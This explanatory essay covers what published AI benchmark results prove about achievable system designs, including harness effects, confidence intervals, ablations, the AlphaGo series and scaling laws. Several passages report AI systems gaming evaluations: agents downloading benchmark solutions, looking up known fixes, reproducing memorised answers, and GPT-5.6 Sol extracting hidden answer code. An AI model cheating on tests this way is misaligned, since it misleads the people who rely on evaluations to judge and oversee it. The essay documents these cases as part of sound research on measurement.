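# What published AI results show about which system designs are achievable

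## What is a system design, and how can a result bound the possible ones?

The public learns about progress in artificial intelligence mostly from results. A laboratory builds a system, runs it on a task and reports the score. Each report is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how many other ways there are to do it. Readers often infer more than this. A forecaster may treat the score as a sign of where the whole field is heading, and a legislator may write rules for the kind of system that produced it. Whether the result justifies either use depends on what the laboratory built and what anyone could have built instead.

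A system design is the full set of choices behind an AI system: the architecture (the structure of the neural network), the training objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers), the data, the training procedure, the run-time procedure, and the way the components fit together. In everyday talk, people often mention only the architecture.

### The choices behind one score

Developers rarely publish all of these choices, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) comes close. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released the weights, training data, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of six language models. The largest passes 70.2% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. The table lists the choices behind that result. In it, a token is a word or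 a fragment of one, and a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network.

| Kind of choice | The largest K2-Horizon model |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer of 61 layers and 375 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token |
| Objective | Prediction of the next token at first, later a reward for successful behaviour |
| Data | 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material in the first stage, much of it machine-written |
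| Training procedure | Pre-training, four further stages on longer and more selective texts, reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| Combination of components | Five specialist models for areas such as search and tool use, merged into one set of weights |
| Run-time procedure | High reasoning effort, fixed sampling settings, and a harness named Terminus-2 |

A harness is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory and retries.

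With the same architecture throughout, the model passed 37.8% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after it, and 70.2% after the final fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data included demonstrations recorded in Terminus-2, the test harness, from which the model learned habits such as waiting when the terminal has not yet responded. Replies that the harness could not parse fell from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11. So some of the final 24-point gain came from learning to use this particular harness, though the team doesn't say how much. The demonstrations came mainly from two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so those models' designs also contributed to the score.

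Run-time choices can change a model's performance without retraining. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results on puzzle games that come without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest history once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%.

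That example is probably near the extreme. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, compares models under three harnesses and attributes 0.3% of the variance in success to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. Differences between harnesses can also reflect how well they were implemented. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The size of the effect varies, but every score comes from a model running in some harness, and the harness is part of the design.

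### The designs that recur

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary, its state, which it updates at each step. Its memory needs do not grow with the text, but it cannot recover information the state has dropped. Classic recurrent networks are also slow to train, because each step can start only after the previous one finishes.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, removed that wait. Its central operation, attention, compares each token with the tokens before it and draws in information from those that match. This lets training process a whole passage at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and the store of past tokens grows too.

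Linear-attention layers and state-space layers such as Mamba return to a state of fixed size, with an update rule simple enough that training can still run in parallel. A hybrid keeps ordinary attention in some layers and uses one of these mechanisms in the others. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has three linear-attention layers for each ordinary attention layer, and its developers say it needs about a quarter of the memory and computation that an all-attention design would. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines Mamba layers with attention in a model of 550 billion parameters, so hybrids are no longer limited to small experiments.

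A text diffusion model is trained by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having the network predict them. To generate text, it starts from blanks and fills them in, often several at a time, in an order set by its confidence in each prediction. An ordinary language model generates text from left to right.

In network-guided search, a conventional program explores possible moves or solutions, while a neural network proposes promising branches and estimates how good each position is. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is the famous example.

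Reinforcement learning after pre-training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. The model acts in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, and a checking program scores the outcome. Training then updates the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

These entries describe several different parts of a system design. Transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids are architectures. Diffusion is mainly a choice of objective and writing order, and the network inside a text diffusion model is usually a transformer. Search is part of the run-time procedure, and reinforcement learning is part of training. Asking whether a system uses a transformer or diffusion is therefore slightly confused, since it can use both.

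### Design space and routes

The design space is the set of all system designs that someone could build, whether or not anyone has tried. It is enormous because choices multiply. Ten options for each of the six kinds of choice would make a million designs, and each kind has far more than ten options. No laboratory searches more than a small fraction of the space.

People therefore reason about routes, families of related designs by which a capability is reached. The number of routes the field has tried depends on how one groups the designs. Sebastian Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, remarks on how structurally similar the models of 2024 and 2025 still are to GPT-2 of 2019. His later count in *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 entries in his gallery of language models. Twenty-three pair attention with linear-attention or similar layers, nine contain Mamba or related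 recurrent layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention at all. The gallery is one person's selection, and he counts entries, so a family with many releases weighs more. Since nearly every entry uses attention somewhere, one could count their architectures as a single route with many refinements.

Classifying designs by how they are trained gives different groups. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, describes researchers who think large language models are a dead end but disagree about why. Some blame the structure of the network, while others blame the way developers train it and favor trial-and-error learning. The first group would count two models with identical networks as one route, but the second could count them as two if they were trained differently.

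### Possible and achievable

A design is achievable if it can be built within a stated budget of compute, data, money and time. This is a stricter condition than being possible in principle, and a design that is achievable for one team may not be for another.

The measured compute gap between text diffusion and next-token models depends on how the diffusion model is scored and designed. A widely cited study had found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times the training compute of a next-token model to predict text equally well. This ratio of the compute two designs need for the same performance is called a compute-efficiency factor. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) re-examined it by training about 1,700 models. The basic diffusion model had a factor of 17.8 under roughly the old scoring method,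 which tests the model on filling gaps in random order, even though it never fills them that way in use. Scoring the same trained models in the order they actually follow lowered the factor to 12.8. Writing in short blocks and using a network layout that needs less compute lowered it further, to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for blocks of 8 and 3.0 for blocks of 4.

Suppose a team has five times the compute of the next-token model it hopes to match. If diffusion needs 16 times that model's compute to match it, doing so is possible but not achievable for this team. If diffusion needs only 4.6 times as much, the team can achieve it. The factor fell from 16 to 4.6 partly because of better designs and partly because of better measurement.

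The factors hold at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, far fewer than a commercial training run uses, and shorter blocks give up some of the parallel writing that made diffusion attractive. Models with equal prediction error can also differ in skill. Yandex's Alice AI Team, in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), found that prediction error was a poor guide to how models rank on benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues report that better prediction did come with higher accuracy in their own models.

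The budget for running a system also limits which designs are achievable. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on games it keeps private. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best run in the standard harness scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, while the best run in a harness with OpenAI's own memory features scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000. No full run in the standard harness cost less than $26,000. A budget of $20,000 was therefore enough for near-perfect play in the harness with memory features, but not enough to finish the test in the standard one.

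### Floors and ceilings

Write $S(d, b)$ for the score that design $d$ reaches on some task with budget $b$. The best that anyone could do with that budget is the maximum over the whole design space $D$:

$$S^*(b) = \max_{d \in D} S(d, b).$$

Suppose a laboratory reports that design $d_0$ scored $s_0$ with budget $b_0$. Then $S^*(b) \ge s_0$ for every budget $b \ge b_0$, since a richer team can leave money unspent. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the field can achieve with those budgets. It also gives an upper bound on cost, because the cheapest way to reach $s_0$ costs at most $b_0$ and may cost far less.

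An upper bound is a limit on what a design or a field can achieve. For the field, it requires $S(d, b) \le u$ for every $d$ in $D$, including designs nobody has built, so no list of successes can establish it. The 62.7% for Astra was a valid measurement of one design, but it was 37 points too low as a ceiling on the model. ARC Prize still has a reason to publish it, because testing all models with the same plain harness makes the comparison between them fairer.

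A failed attempt shows only that one design, as its builders tuned it, fell short on one budget. To extend that result to a whole approach, someone has to argue that every design using the approach shares the cause of the failure, or else prove a limit. Such proofs exist for narrow claims. For example, a network whose only memory is a state of $n$ bits can tell apart at most $2^n$ histories, so it cannot reliably repeat back random text of more than $n$ bits, however anyone trains it. This limit applies to every network of that kind, but not to a network that also has a notepad.

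Floors can also be unreliable. The K2 Team had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the 500 passing attempts (of 712) behind the 70.2%. It flagged 24 as cheating, including some in which the agent downloaded the benchmark's solution. Counting those as failures gives 66.9%, which is a safer floor if the review is accurate.

### Four designs and two budgets

In an invented example, a test has 100 repair tasks, and a system passes if it solves at least 80. There are four fully specified designs and two budgets. One laboratory announced that design A passed on the large budget. It also ran A on the small budget and design B on the large one, but did not report either run.

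| Design | Small budget ($1 million) | Large budget ($10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| A: transformer with reinforcement learning | Unreported | Known: passes |
| B: hybrid with reinforcement learning | Unknown | Unreported |
| C: text diffusion model | Unknown | Unknown |
| D: recurrent network with search | Unknown | Unknown |

Assume that extra money never turns a pass into a fail. Each design then passes on both budgets, on the large one only, or on neither, and four designs with three possibilities each make $3^4 = 81$ combinations. The announcement removes the 27 in which A never passes. In the 54 that remain, B, C and D each have all three possibilities open, exactly as before. (Whether A's success should still make one more hopeful about B is a matter of probability, and depends on how much the two have in common.)

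Reporting the missing cells could rule out many combinations. Suppose A failed on the small budget and B passed on the large one. Publishing those two facts would leave A with one possibility, B with two, and C and D with three each, which cuts the combinations from 54 to 18 without any new experiment. But outsiders can't tell an unreported cell from an unknown one. Real tables have such blanks too. *K2-Horizon* compares its largest model with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and shows dashes for those three models' parameter counts, although their developers know them.

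In real cases, each row also usually stands for a whole route, so a "fail" in a cell would apply only to the version that someone tried.

A new result raises the question of what it proves about the task and about the system that passed. A harder question is whether it points to a range of workable designs or only one. A third is what goes wrong if people confuse the two in a forecast or a statute.

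## What does one reported success prove?

An announcement that a model can do a task leaves out most of what happened in the test. The model was one part of a complete system, which attempted the task on some budget and under some conditions, and succeeded in some share of its attempts. All of these details affect what the result proves.

Let $p_d(t, b, c)$ be the chance that design $d$ completes task $t$ with budget $b$ under conditions $c$. The field can achieve the task at reliability $r$ if some design in the design space $D$ has at least that chance. Everything achievable then forms a set:

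$$A = \{(t, b, c, r) : p_d(t, b, c) \ge r \text{ for some } d \in D\}.$$

A genuine success shows that this set contains the point $(t_0, b_0, c_0, r_0)$. It also shows that the set contains every point with the same conditions, a task no harder than $t_0$, a budget of at least $b_0$ and a reliability of at most $r_0$. For instance, a system that succeeds 60% of the time also meets a 50% requirement. The success doesn't show whether the set contains points with a smaller budget, a harder task, higher reliability or other conditions.

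A task $t$ safely counts as easier than $t_0$ when completing $t_0$ includes completing $t$, as running a marathon includes running its first ten kilometres. Similarity between tasks is not enough. The coding benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro and the older SWE-bench Verified both ask for changes to real software projects, but Scale Labs, which publishes SWE-Bench Pro, reported that top models scored around 23% on the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

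### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a test of an Anthropic model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

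A single success already proves that the true rate is above zero. How far above is much less certain after ten attempts. The exact 95% interval keeps every true rate under which a count at least this high, and a count at least this low, would each turn up more than once in 40 tries. For 3 of 10 it runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 of 10 from about 26% to 88%. (Both assume that the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success.)

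| Claim about the true success rate | 3 of 10, April | 6 of 10, May |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Proved | Proved |
| At least 25% | Open | Supported |
| At least 50% | Open | Open |
| At least 90% | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The two counts don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this range. If both had the same true rate, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI has better evidence of improvement from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April checkpoint never completed it, and the May checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. This change also shows why a failure is weaker evidence than a success. Few people would have guessed that a model able to take over the simulated corporate network in The Last Ones would get stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, as the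 April checkpoint did.

A low success rate may be enough for someone who can keep trying. At a true rate of 30%, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, and even at 7% the chance is about half. But this is a different point in the set, because ten attempts can use as many as a billion tokens. Relying on repeated attempts also assumes that failures have no consequences. That was true in AISI's ranges, which had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. On a guarded network, one failed attempt might prevent any more.

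AISI states its conclusion as a lower bound. The model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems once someone has given it network access, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A user who needs the system to work nearly every time needs far more evidence than one success. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 90%, a tester needs 29 successes in 29 attempts, and to show that it is at least 99%, 299 in 299. Few reports on long, expensive tasks include close to that many attempts, so most of them show that a system can do the task but not whether anyone could rely on it.

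### One model, two systems

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and the higher one from a harness that adds OpenAI's memory features. The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, but that explains little of the gap. At "high" effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the memory features. With effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the memory features, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

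The 99.9% score is the better lower bound on what is achievable. The 62.7% score is useful for comparing Astra with other models, but only those run in the same harness, a condition readers easily overlook. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

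TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level when run in a harness built by Nvidia, so the earlier score was not the limit of what the model could do either.

The test conditions also limit what the 99.9% score proves. The games have fixed, deterministic rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize said that a near-perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has reached AGI.

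### When the success is not what it seems

In the cases so far, the system did succeed, and the only question was how far the result generalizes. Some reports don't establish even one success, because the system did not do the task it was reported to do.

Training on the test is the best-known way this happens. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each with a known fix and a set of hidden tests that decide whether a new fix passes. OpenAI released it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given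 only its identification number. A pass on such a task proves only that a system can reproduce an answer it has seen.

Models can also look up the answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor cut off access to the internet and the project's history, the model's score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. A success that relied on a lookup therefore leaves open whether the model could have solved the task itself.

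Faulty grading can make a score too high or too low. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required an implementation detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Tests like these reject correct work, so on their own they make a score too low, and the score is still a lower bound on what the system can do.

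When a system solves a flawed problem, there is reason to suspect that it had inside knowledge. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a system without such knowledge should have trouble scoring much above 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%, which is uncomfortably close to that. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's later release notes.

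Tests that check too little weaken an existence proof more than tests that are too strict. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many have overly strict tests, but some have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. An AI-assisted review found such thin tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, and human engineers found them in 9.4%. The best models had scored 80.3%. If all of that 9.4% were false passes, the share of tasks they had been shown to solve would drop to about 71%. It could be lower still, because the reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

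Even a sound test may measure something other than what readers assume. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI fixes had untidy code, while others broke something else or did not solve the problem. METR doesn't treat this result as a limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt and no feedback. But a company that wants code it can merge needs more evidence than a pass on these tests, which proves only that a system could satisfy them.

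When a model cheats on a test, the result may have no stable value. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

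| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, which suits an existence proof best because the lower bound then rests only on successes METR accepts. But the resulting estimate may well be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the long tasks without any data, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The cheating also proves that the model can extract hidden answers from a test environment.

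### Who checked, and what they could see

Many of these problems came to light because someone looked at the individual attempts. Readers who see only a score have to trust that the laboratory did this. According to TNW, the magazine Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The stated hallucination rate, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's documentation for an internal hallucination test did not give the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise an error rate is. A rate of 4.2% could be 1 error in 24 answers, with an exact confidence interval from about 0.1% to 21%, or 42 in 1,000, with an interval from about 3% to 6%.

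Outside checks provide useful but limited evidence. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced the GPT-5.4 figures that OpenAI had reported on that benchmark. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported its score correctly, but the benchmark's broken tasks remain broken whoever runs them. Outside checks also vary in how independent they are. METR tested Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

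An outside tester can confirm a score without knowing how the developer built the system, as ARC Prize did with Astra. OpenAI describes the model in its launch post only in general terms, as the product of years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Such secrecy is common. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) notes that teams can submit results to the SWE-bench leaderboard without disclosing how they got them, and that many entries have no academic paper behind them.

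A confirmed success proves that at least one design works, even if the method is undisclosed. Outsiders don't learn which design it is, so they can't say which other designs resemble it. ARC Prize published what Astra cost to run on the test, but that figure excludes what OpenAI spent on research, data and training, so $b_0$ in the notation above is only partly known. A competitor knows that the task is achievable at some budget, but can't tell whether its own is large enough. Outsiders also can't check whether the training data contained the test's answers, which makes private test questions much more valuable.

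### Lower bounds from paper designs

A lower bound on what is achievable does not strictly require a success. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, has long argued that one can establish a minimum for what future technology could do before anyone is able to build it, using a method he calls exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, whereas an ordinary design leads to a product. The engineer works out a specific machine on paper and argues from known physics and components with understood properties that it would work.

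Spaceflight is the standard example. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him on the early twentieth century, when scientists understood the physics of rocket propulsion but nobody had the metalworking and engineering skill to make large space vehicles. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) tells how Konstantin Tsiolkovsky made the case in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. His equation gives a rocket's gain in speed as

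$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1},$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ the mass of the rocket with its fuel and $m_1$ its mass after burning it. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at roughly 4.4, the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, if one ignores air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. That is hard but conceivable. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, it must weigh over 70,000 times as much.

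Drexler's own main example, atomically precise manufacturing, has had less success so far. It would build large objects from very small parts, with every atom in its intended place. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, he argues that physics and engineering analysis now support the idea, much as they once supported spaceflight. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into it and found little consensus on whether it is feasible. A working factory would settle the question in a way that a paper design can't, because it would also have avoided the failures that the designer didn't think to analyze.

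Unpublished failures also affect arguments made only on paper differently from working systems. Epoch AI, which defends exploratory engineering, admits that it selected successful examples and that the record might look far worse if the failed attempts were visible. This weakens any new argument made only on paper, because its credibility depends partly on how often such arguments turn out right. A genuine working system proves that the result is possible, even if the laboratory failed a hundred times first and published only the success. But leaving out those failures distorts how reliable and how expensive the result appears to be.

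One advantage of calculation is that it covers cases nobody has tried. Tsiolkovsky's equation applies to every fuel, while a launch is evidence about only one rocket. AI has no comparable law that would let an engineer calculate, before training, whether a network will complete a 32-step attack. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler himself recommended starting from existing AI systems. He said earlier writers had no systems worth studying and so had relied on an abstract picture of a rational agent.

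Theoretical arguments about AI are more convincing when they combine parts that someone has already measured. The retry calculation for The Last Ones is an example. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, a system that makes ten attempts would almost always break in at least once. But this conclusion is false if the model fails on a network for the same reason every time, and someone would have to run the ten attempts to find out whether it does.

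## Which part of a successful system made it succeed?

A working system proves that its parts are enough when combined, but not that all of them are needed. A part may be essential, do nothing, or even hold the system back, and the announcement would look much the same. Readers then tend to credit the newest part, or the one the laboratory talks about most.

### Taking a system apart

The usual way to find out is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part and measures the effect on the score. If $S(P)$ is the score with the full set of parts $P$, the contribution of part $i$ is

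$$\Delta_i = S(P) - S(P \setminus \{i\}).$$

How much a system's score drops when one part is removed depends on the other parts. Suppose a coding agent scores 80 with a planning step and a retry loop, 79 without the planning, 78 without the retries, and 40 with neither. Removing one at a time makes both look nearly worthless, because either one can largely make up for the loss of the other. Finding this out requires testing combinations of parts, and six parts that can each be present or absent make $2^6 = 64$ systems. Nobody trains 64 versions of a large model, so most ablations are small or partial.

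Scores after successive training stages are even weaker evidence. K2-Horizon's final fine-tuning added 24 points on Terminal-Bench, but we can't infer from that how much the same fine-tuning would have added to a model trained without reinforcement learning.

A simplified successor can also show that a part wasn't necessary for a capability, by doing as well without it. But successors usually change several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much the missing part contributed to the original.

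### AlphaGo and its successors

DeepMind's game programs are the best-documented case, because each new version dropped something that had looked important.

| Program | What it dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | | Beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made input features, rollouts | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetries of Go, tuning for each game | Beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go |
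| MuZero (2019) | The rules, as a simulator for its search | Roughly matched AlphaZero and also learned Atari games |

The first AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who would win. The move-proposing network learned from human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. A tree search combined the two networks with rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. After the match against Lee Sedol, observers could reasonably have concluded that superhuman Go required a large collection of human games.

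*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play. Its search usually finds better moves than its network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and predict the eventual winner, which makes the next search stronger. After three days of training, the program beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games, using 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

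Most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee came before DeepMind removed human knowledge from the system. An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, had Zero's architecture and learning algorithm, but it kept the rollouts and hand-made features and was first trained on human games. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and Zero 5,185. So 1,119 of the 1,446 points came while the program still relied on human knowledge. The other 327 came when DeepMind removed the rollouts, hand-made features and human games together, and the ratings don't show how much each removal contributed.

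DeepMind also ran a controlled ablation of the network, training four versions on the same games, which AlphaGo Zero had already played. Switching to a residual network, whose shortcuts carry signals past some layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Yet in *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) give most of the credit to the new training algorithm and leave the residual network out of their list of differences from earlier versions. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the new algorithm had produced the games that all four networks learned from. The experiment doesn't show how strong the old architecture would have become by playing itself.

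An ablation result can be accurate for one system but not hold for a later one. In DeepMind's 2016 paper on the first AlphaGo, the version with both rollouts and a value network won at least 95% of its games against versions that had only one of them. That was good evidence that the 2016 program needed its rollouts. AlphaGo Zero didn't use them, presumably because its network evaluated positions well enough by itself.

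AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge of Go built in. For example, it was given the rules, and it trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position, which works in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in one direction. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped these copies and used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go. The resulting system, AlphaZero, won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a chess engine with a hand-made evaluation, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. So a system can play Go well without training on rotated and reflected positions. I would be wary of reading more into the 60–40 score, because AlphaZero trained on twice as many positions per step for the same number of steps.

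MuZero's network also learned a model of the game, which predicts rewards, promising moves and the likely outcome. MuZero's designers programmed the tree search that runs inside this model, and the program still receives the legal moves in the actual position. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay on the language model GPT-3, therefore gives learning too much credit when it says that MuZero learned tree search implicitly.

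Every program in the series combined a neural network with tree search and learned from its own play. Because DeepMind never built one without all of these, the series can't show whether each is necessary. The closest test was having AlphaGo Zero's network play without search. It rated 3,055, about as strong as the AlphaGo of 2015, but it had learned from games played with search.

The human games may also have helped DeepMind find the later designs. AlphaGo Lee's value network already learned from repeated rounds of self-play, which Silver and colleagues call an initial step towards learning from scratch. Showing that the finished AlphaGo Zero doesn't need human games doesn't show that a team could have gone straight to it in 2015, on a 2015 budget. Outsiders could do little to investigate because an ablation needs several training runs, and one run took days on thousands of specialised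 chips, as Tian, Ma and Zitnick (2019), at Facebook, pointed out.

### Parameters or data?

With language models, a mistake about which part mattered affected how laboratories spent their largest budgets. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws, curves that relate a model's prediction error to its parameters, data and training compute. They concluded that the best number of parameters $N$ grows as compute to the power 0.73. Training compute is roughly

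$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens: each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to learn from. If $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$, then $D$ can grow only as $C^{0.27}$. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens.

Laboratories put most of their extra compute into parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* cited its success as a reason to build models with trillions. DeepMind built Gopher with 280 billion. Then Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), also at DeepMind, found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, and trained Chinchilla to test this.

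| Model | Parameters | Tokens | $6ND$ | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 20 |

Chinchilla was trained with about the same compute as Gopher and beat it on most tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, over 7 points higher than Gopher. It was also a quarter of the size, so it took much less compute to run. Gopher's success therefore didn't depend on having 280 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, training a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that compute would instead train a model of about 122 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens.

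*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws (2024)* traces most of the disagreement to two choices in the earlier study. Kaplan and colleagues used small models, and they left out embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token into numbers. In small models, that table holds most of the parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a transformer with 4 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.8 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in the table. One with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 1.2 billion in its layers and 0.1 billion in the table. Between the two, the count grows about 1,500-fold without the table but only 180-fold with it, so leaving out the table makes parameters seem to rise much faster with compute than they do. In the paper, a simulation of Kaplan's range of model sizes, using Chinchilla's law and Kaplan's way of counting parameters,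 gave an exponent close to 0.73.

A study also can't show clearly whether data or model size helped if all its models have the same number of tokens per parameter, because the two always rise together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation (2026)* fitted the Chinchilla and Kaplan scaling laws to runs like this, then predicted results for models with other ratios. On average, Chinchilla's law explained 78% of the variation in those results and Kaplan's explained 50%.

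Kaplan's law may still be right about how model size and data are linked. *Skaling (2026)* combines that part of Kaplan's formula with Chinchilla's exponents. In one restricted set of training runs, the combined law's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of that of Chinchilla's law. With the full set, the two laws had almost the same error.

### Improvements that don't transfer

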